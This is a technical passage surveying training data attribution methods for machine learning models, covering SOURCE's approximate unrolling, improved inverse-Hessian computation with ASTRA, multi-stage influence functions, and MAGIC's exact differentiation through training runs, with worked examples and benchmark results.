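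Representation similarity, which did best on every test in the Singapore study, scored close to zero on the LDS. The Singapore study mostly measured how well methods find examples of the same kind as the query, while the LDS measures how well they predict what retrained models do. Similarity may therefore work well for finding poisoned examples, but it is a poor way to determine what caused an output.

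Li, Le and colleagues also ran a small leave-one-out test. They removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a GPT-2 training set of 1,024, and repeated each comparison with 50 random seeds to average out the noise. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. Both methods therefore capture some of the effect of single examples, but not reliably enough to settle a dispute about any one of them.

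Larger models were evaluated with a less demanding test, the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the queried response rises after one more training step on the top-ranked examples. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF scored 0.99 percent and LoGra 0.55 percent, with LoRIF using less than half the storage. A smaller version of LoRIF scored 0.50 percent with a twentieth of LoGra's storage. On Apertus-70B, a larger public model, LoRIF scored 0.39 percent and LoGra 0.18 percent. The test measures how further training on the data would change a finished model, which may differ from how the data affected the model during its original training.

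*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) shrinks the files by storing compressed gradients at one bit per number, rather than the more usual 16. Whatever the storage format, researchers still have to compute every training example's gradient at least once. LoRIF's run on the 70-billion-parameter model covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, and its developers leave tests on a full pretraining corpus to future work.

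## Approximate unrolling for models not trained to convergence

DataInf, LoGra and LoRIF apply the influence formula to a single finished model. They keep the formula's assumption that training reached an optimum, however well they approximate the Hessian. They also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of the fine-tuning that usually follows on different data.

SOURCE (Segmented Stationary Unrolling for Counterfactual Estimation) is the Toronto group's attempt to deal with both problems using a few checkpoints. Bae, Lin and colleagues later presented it at NeurIPS 2024 under a shorter title, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*.

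### What goes wrong when training stops early or runs in stages

The earlier model has one parameter, whose best value is 2. If the parameter starts at 0 and gets only two steps of gradient descent on all four points, with a learning rate of 0.1, it moves to 0.5 and then to 0.875. If we repeat both steps from 0 without the gradient of the point (1, 5), still dividing the sum by four, the parameter ends at 0.666, which lowers the model's prediction at $x=3$ by 0.63.

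The influence formula, computed at 0.875, gives a drop of 1.24, about twice the actual drop. The formula estimates how far the optimum would move, but two steps take the model less than halfway to the optimum.

With many parameters, the error also changes which training examples rank highest. Gradient descent moves quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply and slowly where it is nearly flat. If training stops early, the model has hardly moved in the flat directions, so no training example can have had much effect there. But the inverse Hessian gives those directions the most weight.

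Training a model in stages, first on one dataset and then on another, causes a different problem. The formula doesn't account for stages, so the usual workaround for measuring the first dataset's effect on the final model is to pool the two datasets. Pooling treats the final parameters as optimal for both, although the second stage may have overwritten much of what the model learned in the first (catastrophic forgetting).

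### Following one example through the training run

Unrolling starts from the training steps instead of the optimum. At step $k$, gradient descent averages the gradients of a batch of $B$ examples and moves the parameters against that average, at a learning rate of $\eta_k$:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L(z_{ki},\theta_k)$$

If the example $z_m$ is in the batch at step $k$, increasing its weight by a small $\epsilon$ shifts the parameters after that step by $-\epsilon\,\eta_k g_k/B$, where $g_k$ is the example's gradient at that step.

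Every later step changes the size of this shift. If the parameters are off by a small vector $d$ before step $j$, the batch gradient is off by $H_jd$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian for that batch. After the step, the parameters are therefore off by $(I-\eta_jH_j)d$. The matrix in brackets is the step's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones. The effect on the final parameters $\theta_T$ is the product of all the later Jacobians, applied to the original shift and added up over every step that used the example:

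$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}=-\sum_{k\,:\,z_m\in\text{batch }k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k$$

Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1$, which flips the sign.

In the two-step run, the gradient at the point (1, 5) is −5 at the first step and −4.5 at the second. Leaving this point out of the first step shifts the parameter by −0.125. The second step multiplies that shift by $1-0.1\times2.5=0.75$, leaving −0.094. Leaving the point out of the second step adds −0.1125, for a total shift of −0.206. The estimated fall in the prediction at $x=3$ is therefore 0.62, compared with a true fall of 0.63.

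Unrolling doesn't require the model to have converged, and its formula accounts for when the model saw the example. However, it needs a lot of memory because the calculation uses the parameters from every training step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model that anyone had fully unrolled at the time had 300,000 parameters. For larger models, some researchers had unrolled only the last pass through the data, so they couldn't measure the effect of anything that mattered only earlier. MAGIC has since made exact unrolling possible for much larger models.

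### Replacing thousands of steps with a few segments

SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and replaces the steps in each with averages. It assumes that the example's average gradient $\bar g$, the average Hessian $\bar H$, and the learning rate $\eta$ are constant within each segment. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent and averages over the random choice of batches.

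These assumptions turn the long product into something easy to calculate. Consider a single direction in which the curvature is $\sigma$. Each step multiplies an existing shift by $1-\eta\sigma$, so after a segment of $K$ steps the fraction that remains is

$$(1-\eta\sigma)^K\approx e^{-\eta K\sigma}$$

This is what later training preserves of an earlier effect. To find what the segment itself contributes, add up the shifts from all its steps, each shrunk by the steps that follow it. That is a geometric series:

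$$\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta\sigma)^j=\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}\approx\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

SOURCE applies these two functions to every direction at once. For segment $\ell$, let $S_\ell=\exp(-\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell)$ be the matrix that shrinks earlier effects, and let $r_\ell=(I-S_\ell)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell$ be the segment's own contribution. With $L$ segments and $N$ training examples, the predicted change in the query $f$ after removing the example is

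$$\frac1N\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}S_L\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,r_\ell$$

To find the effect of data from the first of two training stages, a user puts each stage in its own segment and keeps only the first segment's term.

EK-FAC suits SOURCE because it already describes the Hessian as a set of directions with a measured curvature along each. In each direction, SOURCE applies one of the two functions above, where an influence function would divide by the curvature plus damping. Bae and colleagues estimate each segment's gradient and curvature by averaging over the checkpoints within it. If the optimizer uses momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, they scale up the learning rate to account for it. The usual momentum setting of 0.9 makes the learning rate ten times as large.

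Treating the two-step run as one segment, SOURCE gives a drop of 0.56. This is less accurate than exact unrolling, mostly because an exponential only roughly approximates two large steps, but far more accurate than the influence formula's 1.24.

### How SOURCE relates to damping and to TracIn

Suppose a segment has a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, so $\eta K$ is 10. The table shows the weight each method assigns to directions of different curvature. The last column is the share of the effect that remains after another segment of the same length.

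| Curvature | Influence function, no damping | Influence function, damping 0.1 | SOURCE | Share left after a second segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 | 100% |

At a curvature of 1, SOURCE and the undamped influence function agree, because 100 steps are enough for the model to converge in that direction. At a curvature of 0.01, the undamped formula gives 100, which is farther than the model could have moved in 100 steps, while SOURCE gives 9.5.

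Damping of 0.1, which equals $1/(\eta K)$, fixes most of this. The damped formula is then at most about 23 percent below SOURCE at any curvature. A single segment of SOURCE is therefore roughly a damped influence function, except that it uses gradients and curvature averaged over training. People usually add damping as a numerical fix and choose its size by rule of thumb, such as the tenth of the average curvature that Grosse and colleagues used. Here damping reflects how far training could have moved the model, and its size follows from the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of steps $K$.

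An ordinary influence function has no counterpart to the last column. Further training almost completely erases an early example's effect in directions where the loss curves sharply and leaves it nearly intact in flat ones. If the second stage is fine-tuning, a pretraining example's remaining effect is mainly in directions that the fine-tuning data hardly constrain.

In SOURCE, the weight on flat directions keeps growing with $\eta K$ and never converges, even after very long training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a related result for exact unrolling, which under some technical conditions converges to the influence function plus an extra part entirely in directions where the Hessian is zero. Moving the model in those directions leaves the training loss unchanged to second order but can still change the answer to a query. An influence function computed from the final model omits this extra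 part.

TracIn makes the opposite simplification. At each of several checkpoints $\theta_k$, it takes the dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient, then adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate:

$$\sum_{k}\eta_k\,\nabla f(\theta_k)^\top\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k)$$

Each term estimates how much a step on the training example would have changed the loss on the query at that point in training. TracIn needs no Hessian, but it does not account for how later training alters that change. In the table above, it would give all four directions the same weight.

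SOURCE behaves like TracIn when a run is short, because $\eta K\sigma$ is small in most directions and SOURCE's weights are all close to $\eta K$. It behaves like an influence function when a run is long, because most directions have converged. TracIn should therefore do well on short runs and influence functions on long ones.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on predicting measurements such as the strength of concrete, on classifying images and sentences, and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They normally divided training into three equal segments (early, middle and late) and used six checkpoints in total. The main test was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), usually with random halves of the training data.

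With a single trained model to work from, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task. These are the scores for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, on which the team ran the most methods. The right-hand column averages scores over ten separately trained models (TRAK has its own way of combining them):

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
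| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra unrolls the training run but treats every Hessian as zero, so the estimated effect of a training example never fades. It scored much lower than SOURCE, even though it used the parameters from every step and SOURCE used only six checkpoints. Most of SOURCE's advantage over Hydra must therefore come from its treatment of curvature.

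All the methods did much worse at predicting the removal of a single example, probably because leave-one-out retraining is so noisy.

The team then tested models that had not converged. They replaced 30 percent of the target values in the concrete data with noise, randomly relabelled 30 percent of the FashionMNIST images, and trained for only three epochs (passes through the data) to avoid overfitting. TracIn beat influence functions, the reverse of their order in the table, and SOURCE beat both, as the weights above imply for a short run.

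A test on linear and logistic regression isolates the cause better, because stopping early is the main potential source of error there. After three epochs, SOURCE with one segment predicted the effects of retraining better than influence functions did, and the gap narrowed as training continued. When the researchers instead computed the exact optimum, as influence functions assume, influence functions were highly accurate, even for removing a single example.

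To test training in stages, they trained a network for 20 epochs on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing data from the first stage would affect the network's results on 30-degree digits. In a similar test, they trained a larger network on cartoons, photos and sketches, then on paintings. SOURCE used one segment per stage, while influence functions and TRAK had to pool the data. SOURCE performed strongly on both tests. Across the short runs and the staged runs, SOURCE with a single model typically beat the other methods even when they averaged over ten models.

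The LDS checks predictions about random subsets, but many users only want to find the few training examples that matter most. The team therefore took 100 test items that the model always classified correctly, removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful, and retrained the model to see whether the classification changed. Fully testing one method could take up to 1,800 retraining runs. On clothing images, CIFAR-10 photographs, sentence pairs and rotated digits, removing the examples ranked highest by SOURCE caused more errors than removing those picked by any other method, and the difference was larger on the rotated digits.

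SOURCE lost its lead only on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a convolutional network. When each method averaged over ten models, SOURCE no longer had the highest LDS, although it still did best on the removal test for the same task. The most likely cause is EK-FAC, which needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, including that the gradients at different places in an image are uncorrelated.

### How much of the gain comes from damping

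The comparison put influence functions at an unnecessary disadvantage. Bae and colleagues set their damping to 0.00000001 to be consistent with TRAK, which uses none. The reasoning behind SOURCE implies that this is far too little for a model trained for three epochs. Some of SOURCE's lead could therefore come from better damping, which anyone can add to an influence function without saving checkpoints.

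Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, removed this disadvantage by giving influence functions the damping that SOURCE implies. This was 0.0052 for 20 epochs on FashionMNIST and 0.10 for the three-epoch version with noisy labels. The value for the three-epoch run is ten million times the earlier one.

They also stopped relying on EK-FAC alone to invert the Hessian. Their algorithm, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it step by step. To solve $(G+\lambda I)x=v$ for a query gradient $v$, it repeats the update

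$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigl[v-(G+\lambda I)x\bigr]$$

where $P$ is EK-FAC's approximation of $G$ and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The bracket measures how wrong the current answer is, using the actual curvature on a batch of data, and EK-FAC turns that error into a correction. Suppose the true curvature plus damping is 4, EK-FAC puts it at 5, and both $v$ and $\alpha$ are 1. EK-FAC alone gives 0.2, and the next two steps give 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the correct 0.25.

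ASTRA needed 200 to 300 steps per query in the team's experiments, far fewer than LiSSA often needs. Stopping a solver like LiSSA early has the same effect as stopping training early. Stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ in effect adds $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping.

Influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings when the Hessian was inverted accurately, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6. The biggest gain was on the convolutional network, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6. This supports the idea that EK-FAC caused SOURCE's weak result on CIFAR-10. It also suggests that some of the poor results people had blamed on influence functions came from computing them inaccurately.

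Wang and colleagues also apply ASTRA to SOURCE. They approximate each segment's own contribution by the damped inverse-Hessian-vector product $(\bar H+I/(\eta K))^{-1}\bar g$, which ASTRA computes accurately. ASTRA raised the scores of both influence functions and SOURCE in almost all their settings. The other part of SOURCE models how later segments shrink the effects of earlier ones. They found no benefit from improving it, so they kept EK-FAC for that part.

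The team also found that the LDS fell substantially on images of handwritten digits and clothes when they restricted the calculation to high-curvature directions. Choe and colleagues had argued that LoGra could safely drop low-curvature directions when compressing gradients because damping already shrinks them. But the damping in this experiment was only 0.0001, which shrinks very few of those directions.

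### Whether the assumptions suit language models

SOURCE accounts for which segment of training an example belongs to, but not its position within that segment. It estimates the example's average effect over all the positions it could have had. This average is reasonable for a small network that goes through its data 20 times. But pretraining usually goes through each document once, and with three segments, SOURCE treats a document from the start of a segment the same as one from the end. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) would distinguish them.

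The assumption of constant gradients and curvature is also riskier in pretraining because, as Bae and colleagues acknowledge, both may change drastically while a large transformer trains. Using more segments would help but require more computation. They suggest that software could one day choose the segment boundaries by detecting these changes.

With the Adam optimizer, SOURCE must also treat the rescaling of the gradients as constant within a segment. Combining this rescaling with the curvature produces a matrix that lacks the structure that makes EK-FAC easy to use, so the team calculated the exponentials from a cruder description of the curvature, with one number per parameter. SOURCE still performed best in their tests on GPT-2 and on BERT, a small text model.

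### Cost, and attempts on larger models

SOURCE needs an EK-FAC fit and a full set of training gradients for each checkpoint, so using six checkpoints takes about six times as much compute as an ordinary influence function. A user who wants to trace only one stage can skip the training gradients for the others. The faster version in the table above averages the parameters within each segment and treats the result as a single model. With three segments, it takes three times as much compute as an influence function, and it kept most of the improvement on FashionMNIST.

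The user also needs the checkpoints, the learning rates, the number of steps and, for Adam, the rescaling. As Quirke and colleagues point out, the developers of Llama and Qwen release only final checkpoints, so SOURCE can trace only the fine-tuning that users do themselves on those models.

The largest model in the original experiments was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters. EleutherAI later repeated the GPT-2 test with its Bergson library, and SOURCE again beat EK-FAC influence functions, though both did much worse than MAGIC.

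Liu and colleagues went further and ran Bergson's version on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, comparing its scores with TSLOO:

| Model | SOURCE, score | EK-FAC, score | SOURCE, time | EK-FAC, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 846 s | 171 s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.43 | 28,026 s | 4,560 s |

SOURCE took five to six times as long as EK-FAC in the same library, about what the theory predicts. Its accuracy is more worrying, because on the larger model it did worse than the simpler method it extends. We can't tell from one model whether the cause is size, Adam, the choice of segments or the implementation. But this is the only direct test above a billion parameters, and almost all the evidence that SOURCE improves on influence functions comes from small networks.

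SOURCE has proved difficult to apply to pretraining, even at small scale. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of how models acquire new abilities during training, SOURCE reached a 24-hour limit before it finished computing the curvature of its first segment. The models had only 86 million and 152 million parameters, and at least some of the smaller ones were trained on a billion tokens. Bergson's version of SOURCE also has to run the training itself, so it can't directly use checkpoints from a model trained with other software.

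### Linking pretraining and fine-tuning with two checkpoints

Researchers at Zhejiang University took a different approach to models that go through pretraining and then fine-tuning. Their method, which they describe in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, needs only the model at the end of each stage. It treats fine-tuning as if the developer had added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters $\theta_{\text{pt}}$:

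$$\theta_{\text{ft}}=\arg\min_\theta\;L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$$

A pretraining example shifts the pretrained parameters, and the penalty passes part of that shift on to the fine-tuned ones. The resulting score contains two inverse Hessians, one for each stage:

$$\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

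EK-FAC handles both. The method also works when the fine-tuned model can no longer compute the pretraining loss because fine-tuning replaced its output layer, for example to turn a text generator into a classifier.

Like SOURCE's exponential, the penalty shrinks the effects of pretraining examples, but more gently. In a direction with fine-tuning curvature $\sigma$, a fraction $\alpha/(\sigma+\alpha)$ of a pretraining effect survives. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, 91 percent survives at a curvature of 0.01, almost the same as SOURCE's figure for a second segment. At a curvature of 1, 9 percent survives, compared with less than 0.01 percent under SOURCE. The two methods could therefore disagree about pretraining examples whose effects lie mainly in directions that fine-tuning constrains tightly.

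The Zhejiang team found that its method traced facts back to pretraining data better than a single-stage influence function did, and applied it to dolly-v2-3b, an open assistant with about 3 billion parameters. That model is much larger than those in the original SOURCE paper, but the two papers offer different kinds of evidence. Fact tracing tests whether a method retrieves a document that contains a fact, which is easier to check than whether it predicts what would happen without that document. To save time, the team scored only documents whose text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) resembled the query's, which would exclude any influential document on an apparently unrelated subject.

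The approach still assumes that pretraining converged, and it adds the penalty afterwards, since ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. The approximation may be close enough, because a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate keeps the model near its starting point anyway. SOURCE's exponential is based more closely on what the optimizer did, but it requires saved checkpoints and training settings.

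## Exact differentiation through training, and correcting for the optimizer

SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints because it replaces thousands of training steps with averages. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, instead differentiates through every step of one particular training run to find how the final model's output depends on each training example. This makes it extremely accurate on short runs, but each query takes as much computation as several training runs, and the method can fail on long runs.

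### Example weights as inputs to training

Give every training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss. A weight of 1 is ordinary training, and a weight of 0 leaves the example out. If the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, training is a function like any other. It takes a list of weights and returns a model. Let $f(w)$ be the query measured on that model. To first order, removing a set $S$ of examples changes the query by

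$$-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,,\quad\text{with all weights at 1}$$

Ordinary influence functions and MAGIC both take a derivative with respect to an example's weight. Ordinary influence functions calculate how the optimum would move, which requires inverting the Hessian, while MAGIC calculates how the optimizer's actual steps would have changed, so it needs neither a Hessian inversion nor a choice of damping.

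A metagradient is the derivative of a training run's result with respect to some choice made before the run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presented REPLAY, an algorithm that computes metagradients for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

### REPLAY: working backward without storing every step

Standard software can differentiate any computation, but it has to store the intermediate result of every operation. A whole training run produces too many of these results to store. Even a toy network for handwritten digits would need terabytes.

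REPLAY handles one training step at a time instead. Let $s_t$ be the optimizer's state before step $t$, meaning the parameters plus any running averages the optimizer keeps. Let $\Delta_t$ be the derivative of the query with respect to that state. For a run of $T$ steps, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Compute $\Delta_T$, the gradient of the query at the final model.
2. Load the state and the batch for the last step. Differentiate that step to find how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query through it, and add the result to the example's score.
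3. Differentiate the same step with respect to the state, which turns $\Delta_T$ into $\Delta_{T-1}$.
4. Do the same for the step before, and so on back to the start.

In the two-step run of the one-parameter model, the query is the prediction at $x=3$, so $\Delta_2$ is 3. At the second step, the point (1, 5) has a gradient of −4.5. The learning rate divided by the batch size is 0.025, so this step adds $3\times0.025\times4.5=0.34$ to the point's score. Going back one step multiplies $\Delta$ by 0.75, which gives 2.25. At the first step the gradient is −5, which adds $2.25\times0.025\times5=0.28$. The total is 0.62, the same as unrolling gave. But the same backward pass also scores the other three points, at 0.09 for (1, 1), 0.64 for (2, 3) and 0.90 for (2, 4).

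A training step contains a gradient, so differentiating the step involves second derivatives. REPLAY uses the matrix of these derivatives, the Hessian, only in products with vectors, which software can compute without building the full matrix.

The algorithm needs the states in reverse order, but storing them all takes too much space. REPLAY saves a few and recreates the rest by training again from the nearest earlier saved state. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the user sets the branching factor $k$ to 10. The first run saves the state every 100 steps. REPLAY then returns to step 900 and trains to the end again, saving every 10 steps. Next it returns to step 990, trains to the end with all ten states kept in memory, differentiates through those steps, deletes the states, and moves on to the ten steps before.

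REPLAY needs storage for about $k\log_kT$ states and the computation of about $1+\log_kT$ training runs. With $k=10$ and $T=1{,}000$, it stores 30 states instead of 1,000 and takes the computation of about four runs. For a billion-parameter model trained with Adam at 32-bit precision, each state takes 12 gigabytes, so REPLAY would store 360 gigabytes instead of 12 terabytes.

Recreating a state only works if training gives the same result every time, so the user has to fix the data order and every other source of randomness.

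EleutherAI's Bergson library offers this scheme and a second one that uses more disk space but less computation. According to Quirke and colleagues, the second scheme's computation grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while its disk space and memory grow with the square root of that number. This fits a scheme with two levels. For 10,000 steps, it would save 100 states, then replay each stretch of 100 steps once, holding all of that stretch's states in memory. REPLAY with $k=2$ would store only about 27 states for the same run, but would need about as much computation as 14 training runs. REPLAY with $k=100$ makes a similar tradeoff between storage and computation to Bergson's second scheme.

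### One run or the average run

MAGIC also changes the question. No method can predict from the data alone how two runs with different seeds will differ, so earlier methods try to predict what would happen on average over runs. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of such a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f-f)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\bigl(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)^2}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

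A better method can shrink the first part but not the second. Suppose that half of all training runs without a certain document would end with a loss of 2.0 on the query, and the other half with 2.4. The best possible prediction is 2.2, which is wrong by 0.2 for every run.

MAGIC predicts how a specific training run would have turned out with the same seed but different training data. Only the data changes, so the irreducible error is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

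Someone who wants to know why a particular model gave a particular answer needs scores for that one run, while someone deciding whether to include a document in the next run needs the average across runs, because the next run will have a different seed or at least a different data order. MAGIC can estimate this average too, by repeating the whole calculation over several seeds. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how advocacy on Wikipedia affects language models' values, did this with Bergson, using five seeds for each of two sets of queries. A pilot had suggested that scores from a single seed could contain noise that the usual checks don't reveal.

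That noise can be severe. In *MathaMAGICal*, the rank correlation between scores for the same blocks of training text under different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers was between −0.01 and 0.09. A block that helped in one run was about as likely to hurt as to help in another. The kinds of data that had large effects in either direction were consistent across runs. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were two to three times as common among the most helpful and most harmful 5 percent of blocks as in the whole corpus.

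A third option is to predict the whole distribution of outcomes across random seeds, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues call distributional attribution. It can identify training examples that change how much a model's outputs vary without changing their average. A method that predicts only the average would miss these examples.

### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), keeping the seed and data order fixed when retraining. They trained a ResNet-9 from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and used LoRA to fine-tune Google's Gemma-2B on the pool of about 270,000 instruction examples from LESS. Each query was the loss on a single test item.

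When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the data, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. The better of the two baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and neither did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss. The baselines' predictions were so far off in size that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

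The gap is partly due to the test measuring effects in a single training run. TRAK and EK-FAC don't use the data order or the earlier steps of the run, so they can't capture effects specific to one seed. If effects vary between seeds as much as they did in *MathaMAGICal*, a method that predicted the average perfectly would still score badly here. The results show that MAGIC predicts effects in a single run very well, but they are weaker evidence that TRAK and EK-FAC predict average effects badly.

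MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested removals of up to 20 percent. The one-parameter model shows why. MAGIC's estimate is off by 0.01 for removing (1, 5) and by 0.06 for removing (2, 4). To estimate the effect of removing both points, it adds the two scores and predicts a drop of 1.52, while the true drop is 1.64. This error of 0.12 is larger than the sum of the two separate errors, because removing one point changes how much the other matters. No method that adds up scores for single examples can account for this interaction.

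The decline in LDS is much steeper in some settings than in others. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, computed new MAGIC scores for 500 queries in each of two settings. For a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.91 with 1 percent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 percent removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both levels. Fine-tuning starts from an already trained model, so removing a few passages probably changes the course of training less.

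### Three to five training runs for each query

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each new query needs its own backward pass. One CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on an A100 GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC took much longer in the same test, but the computation they need hardly rises with more queries. With 50 queries, MAGIC needs as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, so a user could retrain the model many times instead.

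The computation is more manageable when one query is enough. A query can be the average loss over a whole benchmark and still take only one backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients this way to choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, repeatedly adjusting how many copies of each example to include. On a benchmark of reasoning tasks, the resulting model scored 36.7 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for both LESS and training on all the data. On a general-knowledge benchmark, it scored 42.5 percent, compared with 41.8 for LESS and 41.2 for all the data. There were signs of overfitting, as expected when tuning 270,679 counts against a handful of target questions.

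Chen and colleagues, including Ilyas, tried to score many separate queries with fewer passes. They start REPLAY from a mixture of query gradients, and it returns the same mixture of the queries' scores. After running a limited number of mixtures, they estimate each query's scores as the closest combination of the mixed scores. Finding that combination takes an extra forward pass through training for each mixture.

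Their method SPELL chooses mixtures so that every query counts equally. With 500 queries and 100 backward passes, it had an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for full MAGIC, so it reached roughly half the accuracy with a fifth of the passes. Their other method, MAGE, approximates the full table of scores more closely, with a relative error of 0.16 on CIFAR-10 against SPELL's 0.78, but its LDS was only 0.34. A few queries with very large scores dominate the total error, and MAGE estimates those well by sacrificing accuracy on the rest.

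### Training has to be smooth

A derivative is a useful guide only if the function is roughly linear over small changes. If a small increase in an example's weight changes the query by some amount, an increase twice as large should change it by about twice that amount. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often don't meet this condition, and that REPLAY then returns infinite or useless values.

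They measure smoothness by training three times, once on the original data, once with a small change to the data, and once with twice that change. For each parameter, they check whether the first and second halves of the change moved it in the same direction. They then average the results, giving more weight to the parameters that moved most, to get a score from −1 to 1. For a ResNet-9, the score improved with a wider network, with normalization placed before the activation functions instead of after them, and with a scaled-down final layer. These changes slightly reduced accuracy.

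With language models, a different problem comes from Adam, which divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so Ilyas and Engstrom add a tiny constant inside the root ($10^{-6}$ for Gemma-2B and $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2) to keep the derivative finite. They also found that training normally for a few hundred steps, then treating the result as the starting point, is enough to make the rest of training smooth. But the scores then leave out any effect of the data in those first steps.

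MAGIC is therefore suited to models trained with it in mind. Users can't run it on a downloaded model unless they can repeat the training exactly, and even then the original training recipe may not be smooth enough.

*MathaMAGICal* (November 2026) tested a longer run, training a model with 86 million parameters from scratch for 30,518 steps on web text and arithmetic. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step backward through training. Over the whole run, this compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, beyond the 32-bit floating-point limit of about $10^{38}$. Nearly 45 percent of the scores came out infinite or undefined.

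Capping the derivative's size during the backward pass made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds. With 12 retrained models per seed, those values can't be distinguished from chance. Stronger damping in the optimizer stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

Attribution worked far better over short stretches of training. On a model with 152 million parameters, the team took four checkpoints, trained for 100 more steps from each, and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 in three of these 100-step windows and at least 0.86 in the fourth. On the smaller model, a 400-step window scored −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so its length may not be the only cause of the low score.

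By comparison, Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 run had about 600 steps and used a network adjusted for smoothness. MAGIC's derivative is exact up to rounding for runs of any length, but good evidence that it predicts the results of retraining so far comes only from short runs and fine-tuning.

### Data value embeddings: one backward pass for any query

MAGIC starts from a query and works back to the data. Wang and colleagues, the group that formalised trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO), had already found a way to do the backward pass before knowing the query. In the unrolling formula, the query's gradient appears only once, at the end. Everything else depends on the training example and the steps that came after it. They call this remainder the example's data value embedding:

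$$e_t(z)=\eta_t\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Here $t$ is the step that used example $z$, and each $H$ is the Hessian of its step's batch, summed over the batch's examples. Once the embeddings are on disk, estimating an example's effect on a new query takes one dot product between the example's embedding and the query's gradient.

The Hessians are far too large to multiply together, so Wang and colleagues approximate each one by the sum of $gg^\top$ over the gradients $g$ in the batch, much as DataInf does. The long product then reduces to a single matrix $M$ that they update while moving backward:

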